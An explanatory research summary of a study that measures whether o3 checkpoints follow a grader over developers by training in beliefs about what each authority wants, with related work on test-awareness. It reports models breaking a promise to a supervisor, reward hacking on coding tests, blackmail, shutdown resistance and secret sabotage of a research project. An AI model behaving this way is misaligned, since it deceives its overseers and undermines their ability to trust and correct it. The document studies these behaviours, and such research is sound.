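During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model trying to please the grader will behave just like one trying to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated these motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

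We can test what an AI wants by changing its beliefs, because it acts on its beliefs as well as its goal. An AI that wants A will go left if someone convinces it that A is on the left, even if A hasn't moved. The same false belief won't affect an AI that wants B. The observer's beliefs don't enter the AI's choice, so we can't learn what the AI wants by changing them.

The simplest way to change a model's beliefs is to tell it something. In *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, researchers told three models in the blackmail scenario how likely an audit was. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability increased, so the models were responding to what they had read about being audited.

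However, a model may disbelieve what the prompt says or take it as a sign of a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into models using thousands of machine-written documents, such as news articles and company memos. They described only what the grader and other authorities wanted, never how AIs responded, so the models couldn't just copy behaviour from the documents.

The researchers also had to give the authorities conflicting preferences. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership followed a style that it believed EU law required, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. To prevent this, the researchers trained two copies of each model on different sets of documents. In one set, the grader and the leadership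 wanted opposite things, and the other set swapped their preferences.

They applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but breaking the promise would help it finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when it believed the reverse |
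|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the two authorities' preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by these factors:

$$\text{early: }\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.24/0.76}\approx 2.1 \qquad\qquad \text{late: }\frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91}\approx 68$$

Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of this kind of ratio to measure how far a model follows one authority over another, including on harmless choices of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The models' tendency to take sides changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law. This counts against the idea that later versions had merely become more responsive to the documents in general.

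To check the method, the researchers used it on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained in a way that rewarded cheating on coding tests. In short programming tasks, this version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

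The promise-breaking result favours the view that a model's own aims and beliefs explain its choice. The task stayed the same, and changing what the late version believed about its grader was enough to make it mostly honest or mostly dishonest. An observer who had seen it keep its promises while it believed the grader rewarded honesty might have predicted that it would continue to keep them, and would have been badly wrong once that belief changed.

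The environment may explain how the model came to behave this way. Højmark and colleagues argue that following the grader earns high scores in almost any training task, whatever that task rewards, so more training should strengthen the habit. The habit did grow between the early and late versions, as they predict, but this evidence comes from a single training run.

The test doesn't show why the model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid modification and pursue some other goal later. Either motive would produce the 87% and 9% results. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, so the result may not hold for longer work.

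### Artificial tests and models that recognise them

The experiments all used artificial scenarios or replayed records, where the model's choice had no real consequences. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and found none whose results could be applied to real use with high confidence. They call the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely self-preservation is.

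A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail significantly more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. But in the maths experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered in a third of its non-compliant runs whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A model that sees the message that way may resist because it thinks the user wants it to.

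In a more recent simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. The comparison is small, and the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written rather than manipulating whether it suspected a test, so something else about a run could have prompted both the suspicion and the sabotage. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down.
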